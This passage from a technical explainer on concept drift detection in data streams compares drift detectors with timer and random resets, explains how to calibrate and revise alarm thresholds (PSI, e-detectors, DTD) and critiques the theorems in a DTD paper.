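| Insects, incremental drift | 15.9 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 52.5 | 33.3 |
| Luxembourg | 48.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 56.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 64.0 |
| Rialto | 0.0 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 34.9 | 27.3 | 41.5 | 53.9 |

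The effect of resets on accuracy depends heavily on how fast the model relearns. On Luxembourg, the same resets lowered the Hoeffding tree's accuracy by 26 points but did not lower that of naive Bayes. Naive Bayes can make rough predictions from a few dozen examples. A Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf and by default needs 200 examples before it can split, so a tree that restarts every 32 or 60 observations never grows beyond that leaf.

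Time dependence is clearest in the first two rows, where labels repeat and the timer was 6 to 25 points more accurate than the classifier that never reset. On the Insects streams, labels seldom repeat, and the timer did far worse than DDM. Repeated labels do not fully explain the timer's gains, however. On Rialto, the last-label rule was never right, yet the timer nearly doubled the accuracy of both classifiers, presumably because the data change often enough in other ways to make old examples misleading.

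Updating between alarms reduces the gain from a reset, but only if the updates also let old data fade. Naive Bayes learned from every label in these tests, but it gives old observations as much weight as new ones, so on the electricity data a reset was its only way to forget. Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained two random forests at the same moments, one on all the data so far and the other on only the latest stretch. The forest trained on all the data was more accurate on eight of the 11 streams, with 79.0% against 62.9% on one of them. The forest trained on recent data was better on the electricity data and both Insects streams. Dasari's linear classifiers, which updated after every label, gained almost nothing from additional retraining.

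Accuracy includes the errors a learner makes while relearning after a reset, but not the computing, checking and labels the reset requires. On Forest Covertype, the timer made 5,524 more resets than CUSUM and about 35,700 fewer errors, or 6.5 fewer errors per extra reset. On the electricity data the figure is 6.0. The extra resets are worthwhile only if avoiding about six wrong predictions justifies the work each one requires. That may be true for naive Bayes, but probably not for a model that takes days to train. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* recommends detectors that identify which class or part of the stream has changed, so that a learner doesn't have to retrain everything after each alarm.

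### What accuracy can show about a detector

If the owner of a model cares only about its predictions and can reset it easily, accuracy may be enough, and resetting on a timer may be the right choice. But accuracy does not show that the alarms came at drifts. Gower-Winter and colleagues call inferring this from accuracy a logical fallacy, since finding drifts is only one of several ways resets can improve a classifier.

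A fair test on real data needs both the last-label rule and the same classifier without resets as baselines. It should also include a classifier that receives the previous label as an extra input, which Žliobaitė and colleagues propose as a way to use time dependence directly. If a detector's advantage disappears against that classifier, its resets were probably only an indirect way of using the last label. All these ways of using the last label work less well when labels arrive late. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (2020), recommend delaying the labels in tests where immediate ones are unrealistic, as in Forest Covertype.

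The test also needs resets that ignore the data, on a timer or at random. Almeida and colleagues tried random resets of a Hoeffding tree at various rates. The best rate was one reset per 100 observations on the electricity data and three per 100 on Forest Covertype, but zero on Airlines. They then substituted random alarms for ADWIN in an ensemble of 30 trees that normally replaces its worst member at each ADWIN alarm.

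| Stream | Ensemble with ADWIN | Ensemble with random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Forest Covertype | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Poker hands | 87.6% | 79.6% |

On the electricity data, ADWIN's alarms helped no more than random alarms did. On the other two streams its alarms may have been well timed, but Almeida and colleagues had chosen the random rates for a single tree, not for the ensemble. A stricter control would reset at random exactly as many times as the detector did, so that only the timing differed.

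Even well-timed resets would not prove that the detector had found drifts, because a reset also helps when it happens to fall at the start of a long run of one label. Researchers should therefore report the number of resets as well as the accuracy, along with the false alarms, missed drifts and detection delay measured on streams with known drift dates.

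## How can the alarm threshold be set and revised?

An owner can choose a threshold by measuring how often different settings give false alarms on the learner's own data. Comparisons of detectors help little, because the same setting gives different false alarm rates with different models and streams.

### Calibration on stable data

The procedure needs a stretch of labelled data in which nothing changed and on which the model has not trained.

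1. Choose a tolerable ARL, for instance with the rule $g = FD/(re)$ from the costs of false alarms and delay.
2. Run the detector on the stable data with a trial threshold. Keep the data in their original order, because shuffling would remove the dependence between neighbouring errors.
3. After each alarm, note how many predictions have passed since the detector started, then restart it.
4. Average these waits. If the average is below the chosen ARL, raise the threshold. If it is above, lower the threshold. Repeat until the two agree.
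5. Check the result on stable data that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Raise the error rate artificially in a copy of the data, and measure how long the detector takes to react.

Step 4 takes a lot of data. The standard deviation of the waits is about equal to their mean, so the average of $k$ waits has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Measuring an ARL of 10,000 to within 10% takes about 100 waits, or a million stable predictions.

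If the errors are independent, the owner can simulate them from the normal error rate, but the simulated ARL is sensitive to that rate. The whole-point CUSUM with its alarm at 39 points has an ARL of about 9,800 when the spam filter gets 20% of its predictions wrong. If the true rate is 21%, the ARL is about 4,600. A sample of 1,000 predictions measures the rate with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so misjudging it by one percentage point is common.

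Calibrating the threshold requires stable data. Hidden drift in those data pushes the threshold too high, and the detector then misses later drifts of the same kind. The calibration also stops being valid after each reset, because the new model has its own normal error rate. ECDD avoids this problem by recomputing its limit from the current estimate of that rate.

### Why a fixed 5% level fails

Many monitoring systems skip calibration and run a significance test on each day's data at the 5% level. That level limits the chance of a false alarm in one test. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

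$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.79.$$

If the daily tests are independent, the average run length (ARL) between false alarms is the inverse of the significance level. A 5% level gives one false alarm every 20 days on average, and an owner who will accept one every 1,000 days needs a level of 0.1%.

Testing several inputs separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent inputs, each tested at 5%, the chance is 51% on any one day. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the level by the number of tests. Dividing by 14 brings the daily chance back to about 5%, but the ARL is still only 20 days because the correction does not account for testing every day.

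### The population stability index

*PSI*, the population stability index, has a customary threshold of 0.2 and no significance level at all. It sorts the values of one input into bins and compares the share $a_i$ of the new batch in each bin with the share $r_i$ of the reference data:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - r_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{r_i}.$$

In July 2026, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* measured how often this threshold gives false alarms. The study drew 30 daily batches from a fixed set of US census records with 14 inputs, so no drift occurred, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

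| Observations per batch | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

Chance explains much of this pattern. With ten bins, a large reference set and a batch of $n$ observations, the PSI of an unchanged input averages about $9/n$. This is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Rare values raise this average. The threshold therefore has no fixed false alarm rate, and an owner who changes the batch size has to recalibrate the threshold.

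With batches of 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected more of the drift than PSI and raised fewer false alarms. When the study gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, the test raised alarms on 90% of the drift days and gave 0.2 days of false alarms, compared with 84% and 1.6 days for PSI.

The study's text also states that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors but made them less sensitive. Its tables do not support this. The counts with and without the correction are identical for all three detectors at all ten batch sizes, and no table gives detection rates with the correction. The study also gives the corrected significance level as 0.7%, but 5% divided by 14 is 0.36%. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4 days of false alarms, although 14 independent tests at 5% should give about 15 days. One possible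 explanation is that the software applied a correction in both the corrected and uncorrected runs.

### Thresholds that need no stable data

An owner without a long stable record can use an *e-detector*, which Shin and colleagues designed to guarantee an ARL without calibration. Ram and Ramdas's betting detector is one example. Suppose a bettor receives a new dollar before each of the spam filter's predictions and starts a new game with it, betting as before that the error rate has risen above 20%. If the bettor stakes one eighth of the money in play each time, an error multiplies that money by 1.5 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.875.

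Let $L_n$ be the factor for prediction $n$, and let $M_n$ be the bettor's total wealth in all the games, one for each possible starting time of the drift. The detector does not have to store the games separately, because

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

An error, a correct prediction and another error take the wealth $M_n$ from 0 to 1.5, then 2.19, then 4.78. The detector raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches the threshold $g$.

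The guarantee follows from how much money the bettor has received. After $n$ predictions this is $n$ dollars, and without drift the games make no profit on average, whatever rule the bettor uses to stop. At the alarm time $\tau$ the wealth is at least $g$, so

$$g \leq \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \leq \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] = \mathrm{ARL}.$$

The argument needs only a limit on the average under normal conditions, not the exact distribution. The guarantee is also nearly exact for the filter. With a 20% error rate and $g = 10{,}000$, the wealth at the alarm and the ARL both lie between 10,000 and about 15,000. CUSUM with the equivalent threshold has an ARL of more than 400,000, because it counts only the best game instead of adding up all the games.

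In the basketball example, which used the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins, the version that sums the games raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, while the version that takes the largest, with the same threshold, raised it on 6 February 2016. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when there is no reliable way to calibrate the threshold.

#### The price in delay

If the bettor's stake suits the new error rate, the sum is only slightly slower than a CUSUM. By the random-walk approximation, it takes about 180 predictions to detect the rise in the filter's error rate to 30%, against about 163 for a CUSUM with an ARL of 10,000. If the new rate is unknown, spreading the money over many stakes lengthens the delay. Shin and colleagues used 69 stakes for the Cavaliers' wins and losses and 190 for the points margins. For the filter, an even spread over 69 stakes would add at most 150 predictions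 to the delay.

In a simulation with an ARL of 500, the chance of a 1 in a stream of zeros and ones rose from 50% to 60%. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM that knew the new rate and 124 for the generalised likelihood ratio method, both with exact thresholds. The e-detector's worst average delay was between these, although it used the guaranteed threshold and did not know the new rate. When the change came near observation 500, the e-detector had a shorter delay than CUSUM, probably because its wealth tends to grow as new dollars come in.

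The guarantee holds only if the filter's normal error rate is within the stated limit, so a detector built for 20% has no guarantee if the true rate is 21%. An owner could allow for this by setting the limit at 22%, but the evidence per prediction after the error rate rises to 30% would then fall from 0.028 to 0.017, and the first-order detection delay would grow by about 60%.

The observations need not be independent, but the limit must hold after every history. If the filter's errors cluster as in the earlier example, betting after an error makes money on average even without drift, although the long-run error rate is still 20%. If the owner knows how likely an error is in each case, they can fix this by setting separate odds for predictions that follow an error (a 50% chance of another) and for the rest (12.5%).

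### Revising the threshold from past alarms

Once a detector is running, its false alarms show whether the threshold is too low. Suppose the target average run length (ARL) between false alarms is 10,000 predictions, and the owner has found four false alarms in 10,000 predictions. If the detector were meeting its target, the chance of four or more would be about 2%, so the threshold is probably too low. For the whole-point CUSUM, making false alarms four times rarer means raising the alarm limit by about ten points, which adds about 50 predictions to the detection delay.

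The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence. A detector with an ARL of 10,000 has a 37% chance of raising no alarm in 10,000 stable predictions, and when that happens it looks the same as a detector that never raises one. An owner can discover missed drifts only by checking the model when there has been no alarm, or by repeating the artificial drifts of step 6.

### Dynamic Threshold Determination

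*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built PUDD, presents *DTD* (Dynamic Threshold Determination), which automates this kind of revision on top of an existing detector. The data arrive in chunks, usually of 1,000 observations. When the detector's statistic $S_t$ passes the threshold at chunk $t$, DTD runs three models side by side for the next few chunks (three by default) instead of resetting the model at once.

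| Model | What it assumes | How DTD builds it | Next threshold if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The alarm came too late | Adapts the previous model to chunk $t-1$ | $S_{t-1}$, more sensitive |
| Reactive | The alarm was on time | Adapts the current model to chunk $t$ | Unchanged |
| Previous | The alarm was false | Keeps the current model | Just above $S_t$, less sensitive |

During the comparison, the learner predicts with the model that was most accurate on the preceding chunk. At the end, the model with the highest average accuracy becomes the main model, and its threshold becomes the new threshold.

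#### Results

Lu and colleagues added DTD to eight detectors, three of which were versions of PUDD with different starting thresholds. They tested each detector on eight streams with a naive Bayes classifier and a neural network, once updating the classifier on every chunk and once training it only after alarms. This gives 256 comparisons of accuracy.

| Streams | Detectors | Comparisons | DTD more accurate |
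|---|---|---|---|
| Five artificial | All eight | 160 | 155 |
| Three real | The five older detectors | 60 | 55 |
| Three real | Three versions of PUDD | 36 | 20 |

The gains were largest for the neural network. On Sine, an artificial stream, DTD raised the network's accuracy with the KSWIN detector from 77.7% to 94.1%. On the real streams, DTD hardly helped PUDD, whose fixed thresholds may already have suited the data.

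The paper's main example is predicting flight delays from 58,000 records. HDDM-W with naive Bayes raised 36 alarms in 58 chunks and was 48.64% accurate. With DTD, it raised three alarms and was 58.31% accurate. The improvement is large, but the accuracy without DTD was below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Each alarm made naive Bayes start again from a single chunk of 1,000 flights with 679 inputs, which is probably why the false alarms were so harmful. On the same flights, adding DTD to PUDD lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons.

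The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from changing the threshold. The older detectors used fixed thresholds from their original papers, which were not tuned for these streams. DTD also lets the learner keep its old model after a false alarm, which would help even with a fixed threshold. The paper has no test that separates the two effects. It also doesn't include a classifier that never resets, although three alarms in 58 chunks is close to never resetting.

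#### What DTD can learn from an alarm

Each revision relies on comparing models over a short stretch of data. If two models disagree on 10% of predictions, their measured difference in accuracy over 3,000 observations has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points from chance alone, so the worse model can easily score higher. Lu and colleagues attribute several of DTD's losses to such luck.

When the comparisons are correct, DTD's false alarms quickly become less frequent. Each one raises the threshold just above the highest value the statistic has reached, so the next requires a new record high. If the statistics of successive chunks are independent and nothing changes, the chance of a record at chunk $n$ is $1/n$, which gives about five false alarms in the first 100 chunks and two or three in the next 900.

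DTD's weakness is that it revises the threshold only after an alarm. A burst of bad labels can push the threshold so high that the detector misses the next drift. Without an alarm, DTD makes no comparison and leaves the threshold unchanged. It also needs prompt labels and has no guaranteed ARL.

### Do the theorems justify a changing threshold?

The paper gives three theorems, and its preprint, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), contains the proofs.

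The first theorem states that perfect detection, with no false alarms and no delay, may not give the best accuracy. The clearest case in the proof is a new concept that lasts for one observation. A learner that misses it makes at most one extra error, while a learner that detects it resets twice. For a lasting, abrupt drift, the proof derives a condition under which a late alarm is better but gives no stream that meets it, though such streams exist. Suppose that after a drift the old filter gets 30% of its predictions wrong, while a new one starts by guessing and gets half of its first 100 wrong. Keeping the old filter for those 100 predictions, and training the new one on them in the background, saves about 20 errors.

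The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every detected drift triggers an immediate reset. If the learner can ignore an alarm or postpone the reset, perfect detection cannot make it worse off. The result supports separating detection from the decision to reset, but it does not show that slow detectors are better.

According to the second theorem, no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. The proof compares a lasting drift, which requires a sensitive detector, with a drift that lasts one observation, which requires an insensitive one. The cost rule for $g$ also implies this, since the best ARL depends on the costs and on how often drifts occur.

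The third theorem is the basis for DTD. The introduction describes a changing threshold as "strictly superior to any static one", but the theorem proves only

$$\max_{\{\theta_t\}} A(\{\theta_t\}; D) \geq \max_{\theta} A(\theta; D),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on the stream $D$, the left side ranges over all sequences of thresholds and the right side over all constant ones. This has to be true, because a constant threshold is itself a sequence that happens not to change.

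The proof also includes an argument for a strict gain. The stream is divided into segments with one drift each, and the argument is that no constant threshold can match the best thresholds of two segments if those differ. This requires each segment to have only one best threshold. That is never true on a finite stream, because the threshold affects accuracy only through the timing of the alarms, and a slightly different threshold usually gives the same alarms. Two segments can therefore have different listed best thresholds and still share one that is best for both. The proof also adds up the segments' accuracies as if the segments were independent, although the model at the start of one segment depends on the alarms in the previous one.

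A more basic limit is that the theorem's best sequence of thresholds is chosen in hindsight, with the whole stream known. DTD has to choose its next threshold from past data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to choose well. The case for DTD therefore rests on the experiments, in which the changing threshold gave lower accuracy in 25 of the 256 comparisons.

### Graded responses

Much of the difficulty in setting the threshold comes from resetting the learner at every alarm. A learner can instead respond in stages, so that a weak signal triggers an action that uses few resources and can be undone. DDM does a simple version of this, only storing data at its warning level. A fuller version trains a *shadow model* and uses its predictions only after it has proved better than the current model.

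1. At a warning, start training a shadow model on new data. The old model continues to make the real predictions.
2. After an initial learning period, record which model is right whenever the two disagree.
3. Swap the models if the shadow model's lead is too large to be luck.
4. If it has no such lead after a set time, discard it.

Step 3 also needs a threshold, which can be set by betting on the shadow model. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The bet starts at one dollar. Each disagreement multiplies the total by 1.5 if the shadow model is right and by 0.5 if the old one is, and the shadow model replaces the old one when the total reaches 100 dollars. If the shadow model is no better than the old one, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%.

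Suppose that after a drift the old filter gets 30% of its predictions wrong, the shadow model gets 20% wrong, and they disagree on 20% of the messages. The shadow model is then right in three out of four disagreements, and the learner swaps them after about 180 predictions on average. By then the old filter has made about 18 more errors than the shadow model would have. If only the label noise has increased, the shadow model has no real advantage, so the learner rarely swaps.

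A false warning does little harm, so the first threshold can be more sensitive. If false warnings occur once every 1,000 predictions and one in 100 leads to a swap, a needless swap happens about once every 100,000 predictions. In the earlier table, making a false alarm a hundred times less harmful shortened the first-order delay by almost a third.

DTD is also a graded response, but it starts its comparison only at the alarm, when its reactive model has seen one chunk of new data. Starting at a warning gives the new model more time to learn before the alarm. An adaptive random forest does this separately for each tree, training a replacement when that tree's warning is raised.

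A shadow model reduces errors but not computing, because every warning starts a training run. For a classifier that takes days to train, the first stage needs to use less computing. The owner could buy a few hundred fresh labels at the warning and train two small models, one on old data and one on recent data. If the recent one is clearly better on the newest labels, the full training run is more likely to be worthwhile. If it is not, the false warning has used only the labels and a little computing.
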